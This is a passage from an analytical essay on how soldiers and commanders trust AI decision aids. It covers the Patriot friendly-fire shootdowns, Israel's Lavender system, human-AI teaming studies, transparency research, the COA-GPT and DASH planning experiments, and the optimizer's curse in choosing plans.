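The crews' general training was a problem in both cases. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of all the aircraft around them. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2005 review in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, criticized Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures. According to SpaceNews, the panel concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a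 larger part in choosing targets.

### A mistake years in the making

The Army had learned to rely on automatic mode long before these crews reached Kuwait. Hawley writes that Patriot inherited the mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had few friendly aircraft to confuse with its targets, but Patriot had to work in crowded skies. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the guidance to crews was therefore not to use automatic mode.

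That changed after crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. People also reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but none led to a shootdown. The Army came to trust the mode, then assigned less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley warned officials about this in 1992, without effect. He has an obvious interest in a history that proves him right, but the Defense Science Board's criticism of the system's operating methods supports much of it.

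Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default. Training emphasised set drills, and operators learned to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Hawley argues that a semi-automatic system effectively becomes automatic when its crew is badly trained, even if they still have to press a button.

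Kahn and colleagues contrast this with the Navy's use of Aegis, which can also identify targets and fire automatically. The Navy has several sailors check each track and teaches them that its equipment can fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's choices can lead people to rely more on the machine or more on their own judgment, and that either approach can fail.

The comparison is a good warning against judging a system by its technical specifications alone, but it can't show which service's approach is safer. The shootdowns happened 15 years apart, and the crews faced different threats. The Navy training manual quoted in the study dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* fired, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had learned to think. The manual is also only partly cautious. If time is short and an aircraft hasn't given the correct identification reply, sailors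 are supposed to assume it is an enemy.

To judge who was responsible for a mistake, it helps to imagine a different operator in the same position. If someone with the same training, rules and equipment would probably have fired too, correcting one person's bias won't prevent the next shootdown. The Tornado looks like such a case. The *Vincennes* is less clear, because one officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and another could have found its true altitude by looking down.

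### Lavender and the time allowed for a check

An organisation can also decide in advance how many targets it wants and how much error it will tolerate. This possibility drew public attention in April 2024, when the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published six intelligence officers' account of Lavender, software that Israel used to rate people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people. By their account, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

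The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and outsiders can't settle the matter without records of the individual checks. A system officially described as a database can still determine in practice which names reach an officer.

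If the officers' account is right, automation bias explains only part of what happened. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take nearly 6,200 hours, or about three years of 40-hour weeks. A commander who wants the whole list quickly and doesn't assign many more people to it is choosing short checks, and officers who distrusted the software would face the same deadline.

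That would also make Lavender consistent with the *Black Box Warfare* experiment, in which Israeli military personnel were more willing to approve strikes on human advice than on a machine's. An army can require people to rely on a machine even if they would privately prefer another source.

Later reporting put more weight on the orders that commanders gave. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. Making Lavender more accurate would not have changed that limit. Even a correctly identified target may be at home with his family, and someone must still decide whether the harm from striking him there is acceptable.

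### Maven and the speed of a war

The question of pace arises on a larger scale with the Maven Smart System, which the United States used in its 2026 war with Iran. Maven combines information from many sensors and helps military staff find targets and assign weapons to them. Its speed could give people more time to examine each target, or it could lead commanders to demand more targets from the same people.

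Suppose three officers divide the work of reviewing 90 proposed targets an hour, so each target gets two minutes. If faster software doubles the number of proposals and the staff stays the same size, each target gets one minute. Requiring two officers to approve each target would cut each review to 30 seconds, unless the army also added staff. A headquarters could then report more human approvals while each officer checked targets less carefully.

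The number of targets struck in a campaign is weak evidence of how well people reviewed them. To judge Maven's part in a mistaken strike, an inquiry would need to establish whether the software proposed the target or only displayed one that people had already chosen. It would also need to establish how old the information was, what the reviewer could see, and how much time the reviewer had. Old intelligence about a building could lead to the same strike whether planners used Maven or a paper map, and blaming the software in that case would leave the bad record in place for the next target list.

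A commander's statement that a human makes the final decision reveals little about how carefully that person reviews each proposal. The statement is true whether an officer studies a building for an hour or approves it as a target in ten seconds. The share of proposals that reviewers reject would be more informative, provided that somebody also checked a sample of the approved ones, because a low rejection rate could mean either that the proposals were good or that reviewers were not examining them.

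### Two mistakes in eleven

Investigators usually study a failure because someone died, and they don't write long reports about crews that correctly chose not to fire on an airliner. Their inquiries can therefore explain how a mistake happens, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens.

Patriot is unusual in having at least a partial count of its engagements. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriot batteries appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles in the 2003 invasion, as well as the two friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of engagements that hit friendly forces at 18%, or two in eleven. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%, if each engagement is treated as an independent trial.

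The 18% also describes only the occasions when Patriot fired. Suppose friendly aircraft flew through its coverage 10,000 times, a figure invented for illustration. Two shootdowns would then be one for every 5,000 flights, or 0.02%. Both percentages would be correct, but the 18% is relevant to how far to trust a decision to fire, while the 0.02% describes the danger to a passing pilot.

The two shootdowns don't show how often operators relied on Patriot when they shouldn't have. To measure that, the Army would also have to count the times the software misidentified an aircraft and the crew noticed in time. The same two shootdowns could have happened whether crews caught 98 out of 100 misidentifications or missed the only two.

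## Matching a soldier's trust to the machine's reliability

If two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, its decisions to fire were right about 82% of the time. Whether 82% is good enough depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Call the chance that a recommendation is right p, the cost of acting on it wrongly C1, and the cost of wrongly holding back C2. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C2. Acting is therefore the better choice when

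p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If striking a farmer is 19 times as bad as letting an armoured vehicle go, the squad leader needs at least a 95% chance (19 ÷ 20) that the target is real before striking. For Patriot, an 82% chance that the target was real justified firing only if shooting down a friendly aircraft was less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. With a warning of mortar fire, the worse mistake is to ignore a real one. If that is 19 times as bad as taking cover for nothing, a 5% chance that the warning is real is enough to justify taking cover.

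The rule depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so nobody has to assign a value to a farmer's life. A commander can set the ratio before the patrol, when there is time to debate it, and change it for a vehicle about to fire on the squad.

The leader at the farm can also look again. If twenty seconds of video would settle the question, watching it is worthwhile whenever the delay would do less harm than the better of the other two choices. With harms of 19 and 1 and a 96% chance of being right, acting has an expected harm of 0.04 × 19 = 0.76. A leader who has passed the 95% threshold should still watch the video if the expected harm from the delay is below 0.76.

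### A score from somewhere else

The p in the formula is the chance that the object is an enemy vehicle. The tractor's score of 0.87 applies only to the label "vehicle", which is correct for a tractor, so the leader can't use it as p.

Even a confidence score that answers the right question can be wrong in a new place. Developers check scores against test images so that labels scored 0.87 are right about 87% of the time. Suppose the software labels 90% of armoured vehicles "armoured" and wrongly gives 10% of other vehicles the same label. On a training range where half the vehicles are armoured, 90% of its "armoured" labels are right. On farmland where only 5% of vehicles are armoured, 1,000 vehicles include 50 armoured ones. The software correctly labels 45 of those and wrongly labels 95 of the other 950 "armoured". Only 45 of its 140 "armoured" labels, or 32%, are right, although it recognises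 each kind of vehicle as well as before.

The software may well be worse at recognising vehicles that are seen at dusk, covered by tarpaulins or absent from its training images. An intelligence officer who knows roughly what vehicles are in the area can correct for the shortage of armoured ones, but only tests in similar conditions can show how much worse the software is at telling vehicles apart.

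Adding a human partner doesn't necessarily improve results when an AI faces unfamiliar cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that used three difficult tasks with examples unlike the AI's training data. People working with the AI did no better than the AI alone.

Trust can also lag behind a change in accuracy. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, had 14 military pilots and 14 novices direct uncrewed aircraft from an F-16 simulator. A tablet gave each possible target a confidence score, and in some missions the scores were false. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. They rated their trust at 3.82 out of 5 in missions where the scores were accurate throughout or at the start, and at 2.37 in the others. When accuracy changed partway through a mission, trust did not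 change significantly. The paper's text and table give different orders of good and bad scores for two missions, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, a leader who has watched the planner do well in open fields may trust it just as much in the farmyard, even if it does worse there.

### When a human check helps

A reviewer who catches 40% of a machine's errors and overturns only 5% of its correct answers can lower overall accuracy. Suppose the machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. The reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 wrong answers but overturns 45 of the right ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

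A machine that is 90% accurate gives nine correct answers for every wrong one. A reviewer therefore raises accuracy only if their rate of catching errors is more than nine times their rate of overturning correct answers. If the machine were 99% accurate, the ratio would have to be more than 99.

Accuracy can be misleading because it counts every mistake equally. Suppose all 1,000 answers are proposals to act, which the reviewer can approve or cancel. The table shows the weighted total of the mistakes, with each mistake of the less serious kind counting as 1.

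| Cost of acting wrongly : cost of wrongly holding back | Act on every proposal | Act only on approved proposals | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 100 | 105 | 900 |
| 5 : 1 | 500 | 345 | 900 |
| 19 : 1 | 1,900 | 1,185 | 900 |
| 1 : 19 | 100 | 915 | 17,100 |

The reviewer who lowered accuracy still reduces the total harm from errors by almost a third if a false alarm is five times as harmful as a miss. But for mortar warnings, where a miss is nineteen times as harmful as a false alarm, review makes the total harm nine times higher because the reviewer cancels 45 real warnings.

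At 19 to 1, review still helps, but never acting is better. The reviewer approves 915 proposals, of which 855 (93.4%) are right, just short of the 95% threshold. Catching 56 of the 100 errors instead of 40 would bring the share above 95%. So an official who knows that review reduces mistaken strikes still has to ask whether the approved strikes are reliable enough.

### Pairs against the better partner

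*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

People and AI working together outperformed either alone when the people were the better partner (+0.46 against people alone), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

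| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, a leader who knows farm machinery well would judge when to do so better than one who has never seen a tractor with a boom.

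Newer results have not removed the problem. *Confirmation bias* notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same pattern as in 2024, with human-AI teams doing better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (−0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The −0.35 figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone.

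Suppliers can also fail to compare soldiers using an AI planner with the planner working alone. Showing that soldiers do better with the planner doesn't show that they improve its decisions. An army may still want a person to approve strikes for legal or moral reasons, but it should know whether that person is also reducing mistakes.

These averages may be too pessimistic for a squad. The 2024 analysis left out tasks that one partner could not do alone. The farm is partly such a task, because the drones can see behind the barn but only the leader knows that the machine gunner can't run. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the work, although other differences between the experiments might explain this. For example, the planner could compare routes for exposure to known enemy positions while the leader judges whether the squad can walk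 them.

### Telling soldiers how reliable the aid is

The simplest remedy is to tell soldiers how often the machine is right. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in 2009 with 24 people in a simulated shooting task. Their aid could confirm a friend with a working transponder, but otherwise it displayed only "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder had failed. The researchers told half the participants how reliable the aid was. This group adjusted their readiness to shoot to the aid's reliability more appropriately than the participants who had to work it out themselves.

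Disclosure did not help in a Canadian experiment with a different kind of fault. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), 24 people played an infantry soldier with a handheld map of friendly positions. They shot at friends more often when the map ran ten seconds late than when it was live. Telling them about the delay made no detectable difference (p = 0.822; a value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence of a difference). The block with the warning always came after the one without it, so habits formed in the earlier block may have hidden some benefit.

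A simpler explanation is also possible: someone who knows that a map is ten seconds old still doesn't know where a friend is now. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres a second, the friend could be anywhere within 15 metres of the dot, and a running soldier could be much further away. Drawing a circle of that radius around the dot would show the shooter roughly where the friend could be, which the warning alone did not.

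Disclosure can also make people follow a machine's tendencies more closely. In Motherboard's *can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, Justin Hollands described later tests of an aid that was better at detecting either soldiers or civilians. People who knew about this bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whatever its bias, but this doesn't show that knowing about the bias made them more accurate. The West Point cadets also relied more on an adviser described as well tested, although its advice was no better.

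A reliability figure therefore has to be accurate for the conditions in which the soldier will use it. "90% accurate" would mislead the leader at the farm. It would be more useful to say that the machine is right about armoured vehicles nine times in ten on open ground and one time in three among farm machinery, and that it has not been tested at dusk. Reading this before the patrol adds almost nothing to the leader's workload during the approach.

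### Showing the planner's reasons

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed a model of what a machine should reveal, usually known as Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency. It has three levels, which parallel Endsley's levels of situational awareness. For a route, the planner might display:

1. its goal and proposal: reach the farm by the eastern track
2. its reasons: a machine gun by the barn covers the road
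3. the expected result and its uncertainty: arrival in twelve minutes, with the last 200 metres unsearched

Two studies of uncrewed vehicles reported in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) found that this kind of display could improve performance and help people match their trust to the machine's reliability, without necessarily raising workload. Adding information about uncertainty to the display did not increase trust any further. Showing it can still be useful, because the purpose is to make trust accurate, which sometimes means lowering it.

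In the Army RoboLeader experiments reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while a software agent recommended route changes. In one experiment, participants had information only about their current route. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, but adding further, ambiguous information made them more complacent again, lowered their performance, and made their trust match the agent's reliability less well.

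At the farm, the leader can weigh a reason like "machine gun by the barn, seen two minutes ago." Adding "possible patrol, forty minutes ago" raises a question the leader can't answer, and accepting the proposal is an easy way to stop thinking about it.

Other papers from the RoboLeader work support this explanation, though they probably draw on some of the same experiments. *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that automation bias rose and performance fell when the agent revealed more. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that effort and complacent behaviour increased together. *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) analyses eye movements and suggests that people who saw no reasons were probably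 complacent, while those who saw the most were more likely overwhelmed. Both groups accepted bad advice, so a log of their decisions would look the same.

When participants in the second convoy experiment also had information about the suggested alternative route, seeing the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Showing the hazards on both routes may therefore partly replace an explanation, because the leader can compare the routes directly.

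*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that letting them choose the amount of transparency was no better than a fixed setting. Letting each soldier choose how much reasoning to see may therefore not help. For a headset, one short reason and one stated uncertainty would be a sensible default, with the rest on the handheld map.

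### Making people answer first

Asking the leader for an answer before showing the planner's can reduce over-reliance, according to preliminary evidence on second opinions. It also produces two separate judgments, which are more likely to be correct when they agree. For example, if the planner is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the leader is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 97% of the time.

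- Both are right in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases.
- Both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of cases.
- They disagree in the other 26%.

When they agree, they are right in 72 of 74 cases, or 97%, which meets the 95% threshold that neither could reach alone. When they disagree, the planner is right in only 18 of 26 cases, or 69%, so the leader should hold back and look again.

The calculation fails if the same thing, such as a tarpaulin, fools both the leader and the planner. It also fails if the leader has already seen the red marker, because the leader may then just be repeating the planner's answer.

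Medical diagnosis offers some support for combining separate judgments. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 cases. Combined diagnoses from people and AI were more accurate than those from either alone, because the two made different errors. The doctors worked from written cases, however, while a squad leader may get only a glimpse of the tractor.

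The headset would show the image without a label, take the leader's answer, and only then show the planner's. Of the remedies here, this adds the most work for the leader, who has to examine the object without help. The leader doesn't have time to do that for every detection, but checking the two or three attacks proposed in an hour would take a minute at most, at twenty seconds each. The headset should never hold back a warning of incoming fire to get an independent answer.

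### Training on the machine's failures

People can learn when to trust a machine only if they find out when it was wrong, and in most experiments they don't. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

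The effect of explanations seemed to depend on whether people also received feedback. Human-machine combinations with explanations but no feedback did worse than the better partner alone (−0.31). Those with both tended to do better (+0.30), although the uncertainty range included no gain. None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. Still, it is plausible that feedback helps people judge explanations. A soldier who reads "boom resembles a gun barrel" can learn to distrust that reason only after finding out what was under some of the tarpaulins.

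In combat, a squad may not find out whether the AI was right until weeks later, if ever. In an exercise, they can walk up and check within a minute. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Hay argues that units should train with AI that is wrong, slow, silent or deliberately deceived, just as they practise with map and compass in case satellite navigation fails. He bases this on reasoning rather than experimental results.

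Squads need different training for a planner that stops than for one that is wrong. A squad knows it has to work by hand when the planner stops, but the display looks normal when the planner is wrong, so the leader has to learn which situations call for a closer look. A useful exercise would mix armoured vehicles with farm machinery at several distances and in failing light, then reveal each answer along with the reason for the planner's output.

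Too many staged failures could teach soldiers to reject a good planner. If the planner is wrong in half the training cases but only one in twenty on patrol, instructors should tell soldiers this and explain why they chose difficult cases. They should also include failures from the start, since Scielzo and Lin's participants seemed to decide early how much to trust. The extra workload falls mostly in training, where an overloaded leader can stop and ask questions.

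### Is calibration the wrong target?

All these remedies assume that the machine has a reliability that trust can match. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that this assumption holds for some military tasks but not others, using John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. Classifying a vehicle is a puzzle, because it has a right answer that somebody can check. Judging enemy intent and choosing a plan are mysteries. Even the outcome of a plan doesn't settle whether the advice was good, because the best available plan may fail and a badly reasoned one may succeed.

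Pfaff also cites Zerilli and colleagues' argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. He would ask about "cognitive fit", or whether the people, software and procedures together suit their situation, instead of asking "Is the model reliable?" He asks whether the system presents relevant information clearly, produces plausible explanations, and revises them in response to feedback.

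He accepts reliability as a standard for classifiers, so his objection doesn't apply to the tractor. It applies much more strongly to the planner's route and to any prediction of what the enemy will do next. A leader can't learn how the rejected route would have turned out. An enemy who notices that squads keep using the eastern track will also move the machine gun, so last month's success rate is a poor guide.

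Many plans contain predictions that people can check. If the planner gives a route a 70% chance of staying unseen, an army can collect a hundred such predictions from exercises and count how many squads stayed unseen. If only 40 did, soldiers should trust the figure less, even though nobody can say whether any one route was the best choice. A prediction such as "The enemy will counterattack within two hours" can be checked the same way. Nobody can check the judgment that reaching the objective was worth the risk, so a reliability figure should not be presented as covering it.

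Fit also needs its own standard. Pfaff writes that predators don't have to catch all their prey, "just enough to survive", which describes the success rate of the whole hunt rather than the quality of the animal's eyesight. His proposal is therefore best read as a call to measure the whole team as well as the model. Evidence on human-AI pairs supports this, because a good model and a good soldier can do worse together than the better one alone. But the claim that reliable AI is the most dangerous goes too far, because a better AI planner can lead to fewer total mistakes even if the leader stops checking it.

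The threshold for acting also holds up against this objection, because using it doesn't require an exact probability. Suppose the planner's assessment of the enemy has between a 60% and 90% chance of being right, and no one can narrow that range. If a wrong move and a wrong delay would be equally harmful, the threshold is 50% and the squad can go. If the action is a strike that requires 95%, the whole range is too low. The leader faces a hard choice only when the threshold is inside the range, say at 75%. Then it makes sense to send a drone for another look or take a step the squad can reverse, such as moving to the next hedge.

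## Checking what an automated planner is optimising

A planner whose forecasts are all correct can still send a squad the wrong way, because its orders also depend on how much each outcome counts. If S(a) is the score that an optimiser gives plan a, the squad receives

a* = the plan with the highest S(a)

The score is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the commander wants. If V(a) is how good the plan would really be by the commander's own standards, then

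S(a) = V(a) + objective error + estimation error

Objective error comes from counting the wrong things or giving them the wrong weights. Estimation error comes from wrong forecasts, for example because no drone has spotted a machine gun. Better sensors reduce estimation error but not objective error.

### One weight and two routes

The squad can reach the farm by the road or by the eastern track. The planner adds 10 points for each enemy position the squad is likely to find on the way. It subtracts 1 point for each minute and w points for each expected casualty.

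| Route | Positions located | Minutes | Expected casualties | Score if w = 55 | Score if w = 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 28.5 | 23.5 |
| Eastern track | 5 | 12 | 0.2 | 27 | 25 |

The planner orders the squad down the road if each casualty is weighted at 55 points, and onto the track if the weight is 65. The road gains 18 points from one extra position and eight minutes saved, but it adds 0.3 expected casualties, so the order changes at a weight of 18 ÷ 0.3 = 60. Whoever set the weight at 55 decided that, over ten such approaches, ten more positions and 80 minutes saved were worth three more casualties. That person may have been an engineer who wanted sensible-looking routes in a demonstration.

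The casualty forecast matters just as much. With the weight at 55, raising the road's forecast from 0.5 to 0.55 also switches the order to the track, and nobody can forecast casualties that precisely. The score also treats an even chance of losing one soldier the same as a one-in-sixteen chance of losing all eight, because both average half a casualty, but a commander would care about the difference.

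The planner should therefore report the switching point to the commander, as in "road, unless a casualty counts for more than 60 points". The commander can then choose the casualty weight before the patrol, and also the ratio of harms that sets the threshold for a strike. The leader's headset only needs to show that the two routes are nearly tied.

### COA-GPT in a war game

A language model has no casualty weight that anyone can look up. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) tested the Army's experimental planner, running on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. A force of 16 units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The model received the mission, the terrain, some military doctrine and the position of every unit, including the enemy's. It gave each friendly unit one command,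 which the unit followed until the end. The prompt asked for plans that "balance cost and risk with advantage gained" and left the interpretation to the model.

The researchers generated five plans with each version of the planner and ran each plan ten times. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each unit that retreated across a bridge and each friendly unit lost.

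Without human help, the text-only version of COA-GPT beat the earlier AI methods on average, and a version that also received a map image roughly matched them. The earlier methods needed up to 112,000 simulated battles of training, while COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds. Scores rose after two rounds of feedback, and the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average. But the feedback was the same scripted advice each time, such as sending both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, so some of the improvement came from the person who wrote the advice.

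COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, even after feedback. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this is because it gave orders only once, while the other methods could adjust throughout the battle. That is plausible, so the losses don't show that the model gave little weight to soldiers' lives. The human expert, who could also adjust, lost the fewest units and destroyed the most enemy units.

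The total score can hide such losses. If all 16 units cross the river, a plan that destroys all 17 enemy units and loses ten of its own scores 160 + 170 − 100 = 230. Destroying 11 enemy units and losing four gives the same total, 160 + 110 − 40 = 230. If 20 points were deducted for each loss instead of 10, the first plan would score 130 and the second 190. The scoring rule also gives no points for seizing the objective, although that was the mission.

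The enemy in the game was simple too. Its ground units moved to fixed defensive positions, and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. Later planners try to account for how an enemy might respond. *IFPV* (2026) tests each candidate plan against a simulated enemy that reacts to it, and *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does. COA-GPT was part of a large Army exercise in California in July 2026. Its programme manager told the U.S. Army that communicating intent clearly to machines is still a major scientific hurdle. The current version lets leaders give instructions by drawing on a shared map as well as by writing.

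### Thousands of options in the DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments on AI planning tools, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each, software teams had about two weeks to build a tool for one part of a battle manager's job. According to AFCEA, the first covered which actions are possible against a target and the second which weapon to use. The third covered fuller plans that included supporting aircraft, timing and fuel.

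| Experiment | People alone | AI tools | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | No time published | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Error rates similar to people's, but not every plan would work |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

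The speed-up depends on how it is calculated. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divides the DASH 2 times by the number of plans and gets a 400-fold advantage. Comparing the times alone gives a 120-fold advantage. The project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave DefenseScoop a 16-fold figure in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The tools were much faster by any of these measures, but an official should ask which one a supplier is using.

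Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that one company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, about 90 of every 300 solutions would be invalid. The errors were subtle. Major General Robert Claude gave the example of a tool choosing an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

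The tools ranked their options by the commander's intent, so somebody had to write code that turned that intent into an order of preference. The plan that doesn't account for clouds may well rank near the top, because it avoids the cost of a weapon that works through them.

The DASH 3 result, 97% against 48%, is the most impressive and needs the most care. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) lists several reasons:

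- The Air Force judged the plans itself.
- The problems were deliberately unfamiliar, and the organisers put the human planners under stress.
- One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- The company with the best tool had cleaned and reformatted all the briefing data beforehand.

Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Henley adds in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation did not fully include weather, the factor behind Claude's example from DASH 2. Staff introduced weather effects by hand, for instance by closing an airfield.

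The 97% is also the score of the best of seven teams' tools, picked after the results were in. Neither account gives the number of plans judged. If all seven tools had a true rate of 90% viable plans, and the judges looked at 30 plans from each, the best tool would score about 97% by luck alone. Luck can't explain the gap between 90% and 48%, but unfamiliar problems and tired people might explain a good part of it.

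In May 2026 the Air Force connected three tools so that each passed its results to the next. One captain said that a task used to take his team up to an hour, and that they could now do five or six in that time (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that data analysis was still under way and that the early results concerned speed and the number of options. Errors accumulate across connected tools as they do across the elements of a spoken order. If errors are independent, three tools that are each right 97% of the time give a fully correct result 91% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, that falls to 34%.

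A later sprint used ambiguous problems in which operators had to weigh trade-offs. Henley's account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no error rates for that sprint. Such rates would be harder to define, because a judge can check whether a weapon works in cloud but can't call a trade-off wrong without first deciding how much each factor should count.

### Why the top plan looks too good

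Producing hundreds of options creates a problem even if every score is unbiased, meaning that it equals the plan's true value plus a random error that averages zero. Here, the chosen plan is the one with the highest score, and the best plan is the one with the highest true value.

1. The chosen plan's score is always at least as high as the best plan's score.
2. The best plan's score, on average, equals its true value.
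3. The best plan's true value is at least as high as the chosen plan's true value.

On average, the chosen plan's score is at least as high as its true value, and it is higher whenever errors can change which plan comes top. Being chosen suggests that the error in a plan's score was favourable. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect.

The table shows the average size of the effect when all the plans are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points.

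| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the top plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 30 | 20 |
| 300 | 29 |

The overestimate shrinks when the plans' true values differ, because the plan with the highest estimate is then often the best one. With three plans whose true values are 10 points apart, it falls to 5.4 points. The original paper gave 2.2, but Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed an error in the simulation and found that the overestimate shrinks more slowly than first reported.

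A planner can still consider many options despite the curse. If all 30 plans are equally good, choosing the top-scoring one does no harm, but believing its score can. Suppose every plan is truly worth 50 points, and the commander has said to go only if a plan scores at least 65. The top score among three plans averages 58.5, so the squad usually waits. Among 30 plans it averages 70, so the squad usually goes, although the plans are no better. The leader's own idea can be rejected for the same reason. A route worth 60, scored once, will on average score lower than the top of 30 routes worth 50 each.

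The standard correction moves each score towards what such plans are usually worth, and moves uncertain scores further. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* recommends this Bayesian approach. If true values average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, then

corrected score = 50 + (score − 50) × 25 ÷ (25 + error²)

where "error" is the standard deviation of that plan's estimation error. A route through unsearched ground that scores 72 with an error of 10 comes down to 54.4. A route through searched ground that scores 62 with an error of 4 comes down only to 57.3, and is the better choice. Without the correction, the planner would tend to send squads where it had the least information.

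### Marking its own homework

A supplier's evidence that the winning plan did well in a simulator is weak if the planner used the same simulator to find the plan. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how badly such a test can mislead. They simulated assigning refugees to cities where they would find work, and built the simulation so that no method could beat random assignment. The usual evaluation method still estimated employment gains of around 60%.

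The usual way to evaluate a new policy is to estimate what would have happened under it, using a predictive model like the one that chose it. These estimates were misleading even when the model was accurate on past data, or when a second model, trained on separate data, did the evaluating. Both models can be wrong about the same cases, and optimisation steers the policy towards those cases. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation.

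These results don't show that the real refugee programmes fail. After seeing the criticism, one programme's researchers produced estimates that don't depend on a model, and these established gains. An army can get similar evidence in exercises by tossing a coin to choose between the planner's plan and the staff's, then comparing what happened to the squads.

### Soldiers as sensors

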